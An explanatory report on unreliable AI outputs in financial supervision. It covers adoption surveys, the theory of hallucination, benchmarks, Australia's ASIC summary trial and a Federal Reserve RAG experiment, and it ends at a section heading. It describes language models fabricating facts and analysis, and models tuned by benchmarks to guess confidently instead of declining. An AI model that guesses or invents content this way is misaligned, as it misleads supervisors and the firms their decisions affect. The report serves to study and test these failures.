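# Reducing the risk of unreliable outputs in AI-assisted financial supervision: safeguards and their limits

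## What supervisors use generative AI for, and how its outputs go wrong

A financial supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks, insurers, other financial firms or markets are sound and follow the rules. The central bank does this work in some countries and a separate agency does it in others, while many countries divide it by sector. Examples include the Bank of Italy, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Supervisors collect regular data from firms, read the documents that firms must submit and inspect firms on site. They can demand changes, impose fines or withdraw a licence.

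Much supervisory work consists of reading and writing, so it is an obvious place to try generative AI, software that produces text or other content on request. Such software counts as suptech when supervisors use it in their own work, because suptech is technology that serves supervisors rather than the firms they supervise. Most of the tools use a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word from the text so far. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this type.

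LLMs can save a supervisor hours of reading, but they also produce unreliable outputs. An unreliable output is one that would mislead its user, such as a misreading, an omission, an outdated fact or a wrong figure. The best-known kind is the fabrication, often called a hallucination, which presents an invented fact, quotation or source as real.

### One document, from submission to decision

Recovery plans are one example of where such errors can enter. Many countries require systemically important banks, those whose failure would damage the wider financial system, to keep a plan for restoring their financial strength under severe stress. The plan might propose selling a subsidiary, raising new capital or suspending dividends. Plans are long, and their format varies from bank to bank.

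The bank sends the plan to its supervisor. An analyst checks it against a list of legal requirements, in some countries using a standard template, and compares it with the bank's other reports and inspectors' findings. The analyst questions the bank and drafts an assessment. Senior staff then decide whether to accept the plan or order the bank to rework it. The authority sends the bank its decision and reasons, which the bank may contest.

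An LLM can help with nearly all of these steps. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) describes an authority that is developing a tool for this review. The tool checks whether the plan contains the required elements, classifies them by preset criteria, gives a rationale for each finding and marks the points that need a closer look. A central team runs it and passes the results as an Excel file to supervisors, who make the final evaluation.

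Suppose a plan states that selling a subsidiary would take nine months, and an annex adds that a foreign regulator must first approve the sale. If the tool reports "sale of subsidiary, nine months", the entry is accurate but omits the approval requirement, which is the fact the analyst most needs. If it reports six months, it has misread the plan. If it reports that the regulator has already approved the sale, it has fabricated an event. In the spreadsheet, all three errors look like correct entries.

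### How far supervisors have got

The Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors worldwide, surveyed members of its Informal Suptech Network from January to March 2025. Of the 42 authorities that replied, split almost evenly between advanced and emerging economies, 32 were experimenting with generative AI for supervision, developing it or using it. Only 12 were already using it, and just one of those had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. At the other 11, use was optional. The survey probably overstates adoption among supervisors as a whole, since authorities that join a suptech network are likely to be keener on technology than those that don't.

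Prenio sorts most of the applications into three groups:

- **Document processing.** Staff use LLMs to draft and edit inspection reports, decisions and letters to firms, and to summarise, translate or extract information from news and submissions. Public products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are common here.
- **Knowledge management.** Chatbots answer questions about the authority's own rules, or let staff query a database in ordinary language. One authority is building a chatbot on past rulings in disputes between financial firms and their customers, so that similar cases get similar treatment.
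- **Document review.** The tool itself compares a firm's documents with the regulations. One authority has a tool that reads auditors' reports on payment companies, summarises them by topic and grades each company's compliance. Another is developing one that reads the minutes of board meetings and estimates how far each director dominates the discussion.

Most of the tools in use were for document processing, while the experiments were mostly in the other two groups. This difference matters because some errors do more harm than others. A clumsy summary of a news article wastes a few minutes, but a wrong compliance grade can send examiners to the wrong company, because supervisors use those grades to decide which companies to examine or consider for enforcement.

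Respondents most often named user acceptance and inaccurate information as problems in bringing the tools into supervisory work. Prenio links the two because staff will not come to trust a tool that gives them wrong answers, and expects both problems to grow as authorities move to more complex uses. Yet some respondents also listed more accurate information as an expected benefit of generative AI. Prenio suggests this is because authorities worry less about fabrication when they use a tool only for reference. If so, the comfort respondents report with these tools is partly due to how little they rely on them so far.

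Surveys published since then show more activity, though they count different things. The trade publication Central Banking asked 35 institutions about AI of any kind. Its *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) reports that 25.7% were not currently using AI, which leaves about 74% that were, up from 24.2% a year earlier. According to Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026), summarising and preparing documents were the most common uses, and 45.7% of respondents also used AI for data analysis.

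A larger survey suggests that adoption is less advanced. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 130 central banks and other financial authorities, which responded between October 2025 and January 2026, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. It also counts all AI, including older statistical methods. Some 48% of the authorities were exploring AI or had barely begun, 33% were running pilots, 18% were scaling up and 2% described their use as transforming the organisation. In advanced economies, 31% of authorities were scaling up, compared with 9% elsewhere.

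The figures for generative AI alone are lower again. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, cite a 2025 study of 148 supervisors in which 36% considered it not yet applicable to their work and 30% were starting to explore it. Another 16% had pilots, 16% had limited deployment and 2% had sustained deployment. These figures can be consistent with the higher ones because an authority where a few analysts summarise filings with a chatbot counts as a user in one survey and as an explorer in another. Casual use has spread quickly, but tools that a supervisory process depends on are still rare.

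In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 70% of regulators named fabrications and unreliable outputs among the top risks of AI in finance. Only data privacy was named more often, at 80%.

### Where the errors come from

**Prediction of plausible text.** An LLM takes in text, such as a question with a document attached, and computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until its predictions match a huge body of existing text. Thousands of documents state that the Basel rules require banks to hold common equity of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, so a model will nearly always complete that sentence correctly. The ratio that one small savings bank reported in the second quarter of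 2019 may appear in a single document or in none, but the model still supplies a plausible percentage, which may be wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave this intuition a mathematical form. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are true and half are false ones drawn at random. The model serves as the sorter: a statement counts as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proved that

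error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

Here the error rate is the share of false statements in the text the model generates, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training text, which pretraining tends to make small. The formula implies that a model which cannot tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones. For example, a question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is about half a percent. If the model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, half its judgments will be wrong, and the lower limit on its error rate is close to 100%.

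A second result, which is easier to apply, is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Much of what supervisors handle is similar to birthdays, since one firm's figures on one date can't be worked out from a pattern.

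The theorem applies only to the model before any further training, and Kalai and colleagues reject the view that fabrication is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, did calculations, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate, but it would be of little use for reading a recovery plan.

The software usually picks the next fragment by **random sampling**, weighted by probability, so it does not always take the most likely candidate. This has little effect when one candidate has nearly all the probability, but when the probability is spread over many, each run can give a different answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

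Two analysts at a supervisory authority who submit the same plan with the same question may therefore receive different lists of gaps, and neither could tell this from a single output. Repeating the question can reveal that an answer was largely due to chance, but it does not protect against a mistake to which the model assigns a high probability, because that mistake will recur on most runs.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort because they reward guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

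Take a question on which the model has a 30% chance of being right. A guess earns 0.3 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns zero, so a model tuned to score well will guess every time. Now let a wrong answer cost three points. The guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and declining becomes the better choice. At 80% confidence an answer earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering pays again. The general rule is a penalty of t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. A penalty of three corresponds to t = 0.75. (The paper prints a penalty of two for that case, but its own formula gives three.)

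Kalai and colleagues propose writing this threshold into the instructions of mainstream benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real-life harm of a wrong answer, which the designers of a general benchmark cannot know. An authority that tests a tool for one task is better placed to set the penalty, because it can decide how many refusals it would accept to avoid one false finding.

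**Outdated knowledge.** A model's training stops at some date, but rules keep changing. Asked about a reporting threshold, a model may return last year's figure in fluent regulatory language. Because the figure was once correct, the error is harder to spot than a fabrication. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a chosen set of documents and has the model answer from the passages it finds. Several of the regulatory chatbots in Prenio's survey work this way. RAG does not update the model itself, and the answer depends on the search, which can return the wrong passage or a superseded one.

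A one-page summary of a 300-page plan has to leave out almost everything. Models follow the usual pattern of summaries, which favour main points over exceptions, but a supervisor is often looking for the exception. Some tools also split a long document into pieces and summarise each one separately, so a condition in an annex can lose its link to the promise on page 12 that it qualifies.

**Faulty inputs.** Firms submit scans, slides and tables as well as clean text. The tool that grades payment companies begins with optical character recognition, which turns images into text. If that step reads an 8 as a 3, the summary will repeat the wrong number. The same happens when the firm itself has reported a wrong figure. Checking the summary against the extracted text won't catch either error.

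### How often the best models get it wrong

Models have improved a great deal since the FSI survey, so error rates from early 2025 are a poor guide to the tools an authority could buy now. There is also no single fabrication rate, because each test measures something different.

One test of recall is AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including business and law. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts from it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. On the firm's results page for the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right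 and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9% or so.

The same page gives a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all its answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, which means that when they lack the right answer, they nearly always decline or answer only in part. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rounded scores imply a rate of somewhat over half. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the next-lowest rate after Google's two, at 8%. It can hold only a fraction of the facts that the largest models do, so its low rate must come mainly from declining to answer.

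An authority choosing a model therefore has to look at accuracy and refusals together. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the older version of the test. The newer model got more questions right (67.2% against 65.4%), but it also attempted an answer to more of the questions it did not get right (72.6% against 63.6%). The two effects cancelled out, leaving the overall scores level. They may not cancel out for a supervisor, because a wrong statement about a bank may do far more harm than a missing answer.

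*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, tests how consistently models answer 544 elementary prompts, written in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single attempt, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated runs, those five averaged 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

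These questions are easy for people, but Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. A supervisor's tool is therefore at its weakest on a submission full of charts and scanned tables.

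Neither test measures how often a model misstates a document the user has supplied, which is the error that should most worry a supervisor who summarises filings. AA-Omniscience tests memory, and a model should do better when it is given the right page. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis also runs is closer to supervisory work. It checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it finds a material fabrication, however good the rest is. An authority could grade its own tools the same way. Even a low error rate adds up over a long review. If a recovery plan has 60 items to check and 97% of entries are correct, an analyst should expect about two wrong entries per plan, with no indication of which entries are wrong.

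### Why a fluent error costs more here

A supervisor's errors affect other people, who usually have the right to object. Prenio writes that supervisory decisions need "a clear and sound rationale". A bank that must raise capital or loses its licence will have its lawyers examine that rationale closely, and a single reference to a clause that does not exist can discredit findings that were otherwise correct. Fernández and colleagues list legal defensibility among the concerns that limit which models supervisors can deploy. World Bank staff who summarised their research on emerging economies for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that supervisors must keep the final say over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain them.

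When an LLM-based review tool explains a finding, the explanation is predicted text, like the finding itself, and can be just as wrong. It becomes a reason that would stand up in court only once someone has found the supporting passage in the plan. That check is easier to skip because an LLM writes its errors in the same assured style as everything else, without the hesitation and misspellings that would prompt a second look at a junior colleague's note. People under time pressure also tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily.

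Errors can also carry over into later work. A wrong figure in a summary can pass into a risk rating, then into a comparison with other banks, and then into next year's file, where it looks like an established fact. If it leads to a demand on the bank, the bank will probably protest and somebody will trace the mistake. Omissions are harder to catch. If a tool misses a weakness in a recovery plan, the bank has no reason to contest the favourable assessment, and the weakness may stay hidden until the bank has to use the plan.

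## Two tests of AI against human analysts: Australia in 2024 and the Federal Reserve in 2025

General benchmarks don't measure how well an AI tool will handle a supervisor's own documents, or whether the supervisor's staff would do better. An authority can find out by giving the tool and its staff the same work and comparing the results. Australia's securities regulator did this in early 2024, and its staff easily outscored the model. In July 2025, researchers at the US Federal Reserve published a different comparison, in which analysts did better with AI than without it.

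Both tests used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Their designs and the errors they exposed are still useful to an authority deciding whether to adopt a tool.

### Australia: summaries of public submissions

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies, financial markets, financial services and consumer credit. It often consults the industry, so its staff have many submissions to read. Joe Longo, then ASIC's chair, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that the trial was meant to find out whether AI could save hundreds of hours of this work (Dew, 2024, *ASIC tests AI usage to read public submissions*).

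The test documents were submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, which followed a scandal over the accounting firm PwC's misuse of confidential government information. ASIC hired Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, to run the trial from 15 January to 16 February 2024. Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators' Jobs Easier, For Now* reproduces the main findings of the AWS report. The team first chose a model, Meta's Llama2-70B, then refined the instructions (prompts) it gave the model, and finally ran a scored assessment. The testers had one week for the second phase, in which they optimised the model and its prompts, according to Information Age (2024), the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

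The final assessment covered five submissions. Ten ASIC employees of varying seniority summarised them using instructions similar to the model's, according to a report by the news site Crikey quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Both the staff and the model had to identify mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, and give context and page numbers.

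Five ASIC employees then read the original submissions and scored the summaries, labelled only A and B, as Landymore describes in *Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees*. Nobody told them that AI had written any of the summaries. When they learned this afterwards, three said they had suspected it, so the blinding was imperfect.

The staff summaries scored 61 out of 75 points (81%) and the AI summaries scored 35 (47%), across five criteria worth 15 points each. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) gives the scores for three of the criteria, and the totals imply the sum of the other two.

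| Criterion | AI | Staff | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Mentions of ASIC, with context | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Recommendations on conflicts of interest | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Length and references to more regulation, combined | 15 | 26 | 30 |

The model scored close to the staff on coherence. The staff got full marks for mentions of ASIC and the model got a third, which accounts for 10 of the 26 points between their totals. A manager who judged the summaries by how well they read would have missed most of the difference. On recommendations, the model scored 5 out of 15 and the staff only 8, so part of the difficulty lay in the task. This would not have been clear from the model's score alone.

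### What the assessors found wrong

The most detailed account of the errors is interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at summarising...*, which quotes the assessors' comments. In one case, the human summary correctly recorded that a submission contained no references to ASIC, while the AI summary included analysis that did not come from the document.

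In another summary, the model wrongly treated legal professional privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential, as a conflict-of-interest issue. It then repeated the same material, also wrongly, as a call for more regulation of auditors and consultants.

One AI summary also missed much of a submission's commentary on ASIC, including a passage under the heading "corporate regulator". The assessors did not explain the omission, but the model had been asked to find mentions of ASIC and may have searched mainly for the name. Anyone who works at ASIC would know that it is the corporate regulator.

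Checking each sentence against the file would miss some errors. In one summary, the model listed somebody else's recommendations, which appeared in an attachment, as the submission's own. Another summary opened with a minor recommendation on government procurement that was not central to the inquiry or the submission. Every line of such a summary can be accurate, but a busy reader may still focus on the wrong issue.

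The model also could not give the page numbers it had been asked for, so anyone verifying a point had to search the submission for it. Landymore notes that the AWS report considered the page number problem fixable. The assessors generally agreed that such summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check the facts and because the originals sometimes presented the information better. One said they would go back to the submission instead. The scoring did not test this opinion, because it covered the quality of the summaries and not the time people would have spent.

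Senior officials gave a milder account of the results. Longo told the Senate committee that the AI summaries were "bland" but not misleading. As Information Age pointed out, the draft AWS report said that some of them did contain misleading information. ASIC's written evidence that month, *Inquiry into the uptake of AI technologies in Australia* (2024), mentioned the model's weakness with nuance and context but did not mention false statements. *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI because they understand the task* (Johnson, 2024) reports that the full report became public in September only because two senators, David Shoebridge and David Pocock, had pressed for it. An authority that relies on a spoken summary of its own test can miss the most important finding.

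Crikey reported in its headline that AI was worse than humans "in every way" at summarising. That was true of these scores but much too broad as a claim about AI, because the trial covered one model, one set of prompts and one kind of document. ASIC warned against extrapolating from the results. The sample was also very small, although its exact size is unclear. Graham Jefferson, who led ASIC's digital and legal transformation, spoke of "50-odd" machine summaries in testimony quoted in IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*. The staff had one advantage, since writers and assessors came from the same agency and probably shared a sense of what mattered. But they would have the same advantage in real work, so it was reasonable to leave it in.

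### The Federal Reserve: questions about nine banks

Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, tested a task closer to filling in a database. They started from a study of how large banks were responding to climate change, which colleagues at the Federal Reserve had finished in 2023. That team had read thousands of pages of public reports per bank and answered 150 questions about each of 29 global systemically important banks. Some questions needed a yes or no, some needed an exact figure, such as a bank's exposure to a particular sector in dollars, and others asked the reader to place a policy in one of several categories. The team reached its final answers after several rounds of review and group discussion.

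Botti and colleagues chose nine European banks and a standard set of 30 questions. (Their breakdowns of the questions add up to only 26, which also fits the total of 494 answers better.) Three financial analysts from the researchers' organisation volunteered. Analyst A worked on six banks, B on three and C on four, with some overlap.

A computer script assigned each question at random to one of two conditions. In one, the analyst searched the PDF files with the ordinary "find" function and no AI. In the other, the analyst wrote a single prompt for an AI tool and recorded an answer based only on the tool's first reply, without opening the documents. At least two weeks later, the analysts returned to the questions they had answered with AI. This time they could accept the tool's first answer, ask it more questions or open the documents.

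The tool used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. Software cut the documents into passages of 2,000 characters and, for each prompt, gave the model the 20 passages that seemed most relevant. The model received at most 40,000 characters at a time, perhaps 15 to 20 pages, from a collection of thousands of pages. Botti and colleagues chose this set-up because it was readily available to ordinary researchers, and they did not consider it state of the art.

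A member of the 2023 team compared each new answer with the vetted one and counted the two as agreeing if they were identical or substantially similar. The table shows the share of answers that agreed.

| | No AI | First AI answer | AI with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 52.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| Low-complexity questions | 66.7% | 76.3% | 90.0% |
| Medium complexity | 61.3% | 69.9% | 73.0% |
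| High complexity | 34.5% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| Yes/no questions | 62.5% | 76.6% | 84.4% |
| Category questions | 29.2% | 35.9% | 40.9% |
| Exact figures | 65.9% | 67.5% | 76.7% |
| Analyst A | 48.6% | 53.2% | 60.3% |
| Analyst B | 33.3% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Analyst C | 72.9% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Mean minutes per question | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The tool raised overall accuracy, although Botti and colleagues had expected it to make analysts faster but less accurate. The gain was largest on the easy questions, where agreement with the vetted answers reached 90% with follow-up. On the hardest questions, where a supervisor would most want help, the first AI answers did no better than unaided analysts, and even with follow-up about six in ten disagreed with the vetted answers.

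The results for individual analysts are more surprising. In quizzes before the experiment, Analyst C scored highest of the three on bank disclosure (87.5%) and lowest on AI tools (21.7%). Without AI, C agreed with the vetted answers 72.9% of the time and needed only 1.9 minutes per question. With AI and follow-up, C took 1.2 minutes per question, about 40 seconds less, but agreement fell to 66.7%, which suggests some loss of accuracy.

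By contrast, Analyst B, who knew the most about AI tools, did worst of the three without AI and best with it. This may be because an analyst who must accept the AI's first answer contributes little beyond the prompt, so the tool replaces the judgement of strong and weak analysts alike. The scores are consistent with this explanation, as the three analysts were 40 points apart without AI and 15 points apart with its first answers.

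### How much the Federal Reserve figures can prove

Botti and colleagues estimated the effect of each condition with a regression that accounted for which analyst answered and how hard the question was. The odds of agreement were about 1.8 times as high with AI and follow-up as without AI, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). If AI with follow-up made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14 times in 1,000.

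For first AI answers, the difference was not significant. They multiplied the odds of agreement by an estimated 1.3, with a margin of error from roughly 0.8 to 2.1, so the tool may have made first answers a little worse or a good deal better. Botti and colleagues correctly conclude that accuracy did not decrease significantly, but this doesn't establish that accepting the first answer is safe. They also report no direct test of follow-up answers against first answers, so the seven-point difference between those two columns may be partly or wholly due to chance.

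The significant result depends heavily on analyst B. The published percentages imply that B agreed with the vetted answers on 11 of 33 questions without AI, and on 33 of 44 with AI and follow-up. The other two analysts together agreed on 58% without AI, 56% with first AI answers and 63% with follow-up. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, as could C's decline from 35 of 48 to 34 of 51. The change from no AI to AI with follow-up was +11.7 percentage points for A, +41.7 for B and −6.2 for C, so an authority would have almost no basis for predicting how a fourth analyst would do. Botti and colleagues acknowledge that three analysts are too few to generalise from.

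The order of the experiment raises another doubt. All the answers without AI came from the first phase, and all the follow-up answers came from the second. By then the analysts had worked through the same list of questions for several banks. They had also seen the tool's answer to each question they revisited, between two weeks and three months earlier. Random assignment made the questions in each condition about equally hard, but could not remove the benefit of practice. A cleaner design would have held some questions back until the follow-up condition.

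The vetted answers used as the standard of comparison are the considered judgement of a careful team, and Botti and colleagues acknowledge that no known true values exist. On category questions, the analysts without AI agreed with that team only 29% of the time, which is low for professionals reading the same documents. Some of the disagreement must be error, but some probably arose because people applied complicated criteria differently, an issue the first team had settled through discussion. Where that team was wrong, a better answer would have counted as a mistake. The grader also came from that team, and the paper describes no blinding like ASIC's.

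In the follow-up condition, answers were not significantly more accurate when the analyst had opened the original documents or sent the tool more messages. This does not necessarily mean that checking the source, a basic safeguard, is ineffective, because the analysts chose when to do it and did it more often for more complex questions. They opened the documents for 24% of the low-complexity questions, 38% of the medium-complexity ones and 39% of the high-complexity ones.

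Suppose the tool is right 75% of the time when its answer looks sound and 50% of the time when it looks doubtful. If analysts open the documents only for the doubtful answers, and this raises their accuracy on those answers to 75%, then checked and unchecked answers will be equally accurate. The comparison would show no effect, even though the checks had raised accuracy on the doubtful answers by 25 percentage points. Botti and colleagues think something like this is the most likely explanation. They suggest making document checks a separate experimental condition. This would show whether the checks improve accuracy, provided a script also decided at random which answers the analysts must check.

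Botti and colleagues estimate that first AI answers would save 268 of the 290 hours needed for the full set of 29 banks and 150 questions. The saving is large but slightly overstated, because it relies on an average of 0.3 minutes per first AI answer. Analysts reported their own times to the nearest minute, and the researchers recorded anything under a minute as half a minute, so the average cannot be below 0.5. The individual analysts' averages, 0.5 to 0.7 minutes, suggest an overall average of about 0.6, which would reduce the saving to about 247 hours.

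With follow-up, the saving would be 203 hours, or 2.8 minutes per question. An authority could use part of that time to have someone find the supporting passage for every answer and still finish sooner than before.

### Why the two tests point in different directions

The two results conflict less than they seem to. ASIC compared its staff with a model that worked largely alone. The nearest equivalent in the Federal Reserve test is the comparison between answers produced without AI and the AI's first answers, which showed no significant difference. The significant gain came from a combination of analyst and tool that ASIC did not test.

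The tasks also differed. The Federal Reserve gave detailed instructions and definitions with each question, and a single passage was sometimes enough to answer a yes/no question. ASIC wanted to find every mention of itself in a long document, so missing one relevant page made the answer incomplete. It also wanted to know what each submission was mainly about. The Federal Reserve's results on its hardest questions, which called for more judgement, were closer to ASIC's.

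The human competition was weaker in the Federal Reserve test. The analysts made one quick attempt, at about four minutes a question, whereas the team behind the vetted answers had spent much longer. Outperforming a first attempt does not show that a tool would outperform the process an authority would rely on before acting. Botti and colleagues similarly advise verifying critical information whether or not AI was involved, noting that overall agreement stayed below 80% in every condition.

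Ratings of a summary depend partly on who judges it. In *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, Araujo, Bruno and colleagues describe research at the Bank of Italy on how readers rate summaries by people and by AI. Readers with more education and more familiarity with the bank's *Economic Bulletin* tended to prefer the human summaries. ASIC's assessors were also specialists, reading about their own agency. A less expert panel might have scored the AI summaries higher, even though the summaries would have been no more accurate.

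Finally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a much stronger model than Llama2-70B. Nobody ran both models on both tasks, so we cannot tell how much of the contrast comes from the difference in models.

The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those used in either test. ASIC's 47% is almost no guide to how well they would summarise the same submissions. A current tool would probably do better on the Federal Reserve's questions too, especially if it could read whole reports instead of 20 short passages. The AWS report predicted such improvement and noted that several promising models had come out during the trial.

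As models improve, their remaining errors tend to become harder to notice. After reporting on the ASIC trial, the journalist at interest.co.nz asked a newer Meta model, Llama 3.1, to summarise the article. The summary was mostly right, but it attributed Llama 2 to Amazon Web Services as well as to Meta. The journalist thought a reader without a technical background might miss the error.

AI systems can also do much worse on task-specific tests than on general ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND asked AI systems to judge whether claims were faithful to policy research reports. Instead of true or false, the systems had to choose among six categories, which required distinctions that analysts have to make, such as between unsupported assertions and partial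 inaccuracies. They were right 48% to 54% of the time. The researchers tested basic configurations and recommend trying newer reasoning models, so these figures do not show what the best current systems can do.

### Testing a tool before anyone relies on it

ASIC's trial worked as a safeguard because five weeks of work revealed the summaries' poor quality before any of them were used in a regulatory decision. Jefferson told the Senate committee that the pilot had been a success and that ASIC would not use the technique. An authority could test any tool it is considering in the same way, by having the tool and its own staff do the same task on its own documents and having people who don't know which is which score the results.

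The Federal Reserve experiment also suggests a way to build such a test with little new work. Most supervisors have files that experienced staff have already reviewed, such as last year's recovery plans and the assessments of them. These can supply both the questions and the vetted answers. The set should include documents that do not contain what the tool is asked to find, since ASIC's model supplied analysis in that situation. Botti and colleagues note that some of their banks had not disclosed the information a question asked for, which let them see whether the tool would decline to answer. They do not report separately how often it did, though that figure would be useful to supervisors.

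In its 2024 test, ASIC gave as many points for a summary's length as for its mentions of ASIC. Under such a scheme, a tool can make up for missed facts by being concise. A supervisor can avoid this by counting harmful errors separately and deciding before the test how many of each kind to tolerate. It should also break the results down by difficulty, because a tool with a good average can still fail on the hard cases.

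A test should let analysts question the tool and open the documents if they will be free to do so in their work. It should include the authority's best analysts as well as its newest. An average over all staff would have hidden the result for Analyst C, whose unaided work was better than the work produced with the tool. An authority might respond to such a result with training, or by letting its experts work without the tool.

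Ordinary workload also matters. The three analysts at the Federal Reserve were volunteers who chose where to work. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that after a major financial data platform added generative AI, the relative accuracy of analysts' forecasts fell on average, mainly among those with more information to process. A test run when workloads are light may therefore overstate how carefully people will check the tool's answers in a busy reporting season.

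If a test of *n* documents finds no serious errors, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. That is about 45% for five documents, the number in ASIC's final assessment, about 6% for 50 and about 1% for 300. Comparisons need even more material. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a tool that is right 95% of the time and staff who are right 90% of the time, a test needs roughly 430 items for each. Five documents were enough to reject Llama2-70B because it was so far behind the staff, but they would have been too few to show that a good tool was safe.

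At about the same time as the summary trial, ASIC gave 150 employees Microsoft Copilot for about a month and then collected their views through surveys and feedback. Asking users for their opinion is easier than testing a tool's output, and it can show whether people like the tool and what they use it for. But it can miss false statements, because employees can't report the ones they don't notice.

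Even if a well-designed comparison shows that a tool is as accurate as human analysts, the tool's errors may be harder to notice. Two analysts who misread a definition will often misread it differently, and a colleague may notice that their files disagree. A tool may misread it the same way for all 29 banks, so comparing the banks' results won't reveal the mistake. Testers can catch such an error only if the vetted answers are right on that point and they look at the pattern of mistakes as well as the total.

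The result also stops being valid when the supplier changes the model. An upgrade can make a model more accurate but also more likely to guess, as happened with successive versions of Claude Fable on Artificial Analysis's test of recall. Most of the work in a first test is choosing the documents, agreeing the right answers and measuring how well staff do. An authority that keeps this material can test a new version much faster, provided it withholds the answers from the supplier and adds new cases as its rules change.

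## Regulation chatbots that cite their sources

Supervisors spend much of their time on questions about rules. For example, a bank may ask whether a new bond counts as capital, or an examiner may need to know which limit applied on the day of a suspected breach. The answer is usually in the rulebook, but a rulebook can run to thousands of pages, and amendments keep changing it.

Several authorities have built chatbots to search regulation. The Dutch central bank began work on ChatDNB in April 2023, and its prototype drew on more than 10,000 pages of laws, regulations and supervisory information, according to Central Banking. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has RegBot, also known as SupBot. GFTN's *GenAI in Action*, a summary of a session at the 2024 Singapore FinTech Festival, describes it as a tool that helps supervisors analyse unstructured data and gives the sources for its answers.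 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, has had an assistant called RAGulator since April 2025. It searches, compares and summarises documents in the authority's own data centres, according to an interview on its website (BaFin, 2025).

The JFSC, Jersey's financial regulator, opened its chatbot Reggie to the public in October 2024. At launch, Reggie answered only from the regulator's codes of practice and its handbook on money laundering and related crimes. The regulator's chief risk officer called Reggie a useful place to start but "not a substitute for fulfilling regulatory obligations".

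Prenio describes three more such chatbots, all under development at unnamed authorities in early 2025. The description of one includes the strong claim that it eliminates the "black-box" problem, in which users cannot see where an answer came from, by citing the documents behind each answer.

BaFin, the JFSC and GFTN give no error rates for these chatbots. The best evidence on how the chatbots are likely to fail comes from similar systems for lawyers, researchers and bank customers.

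### A wrong answer with a real citation

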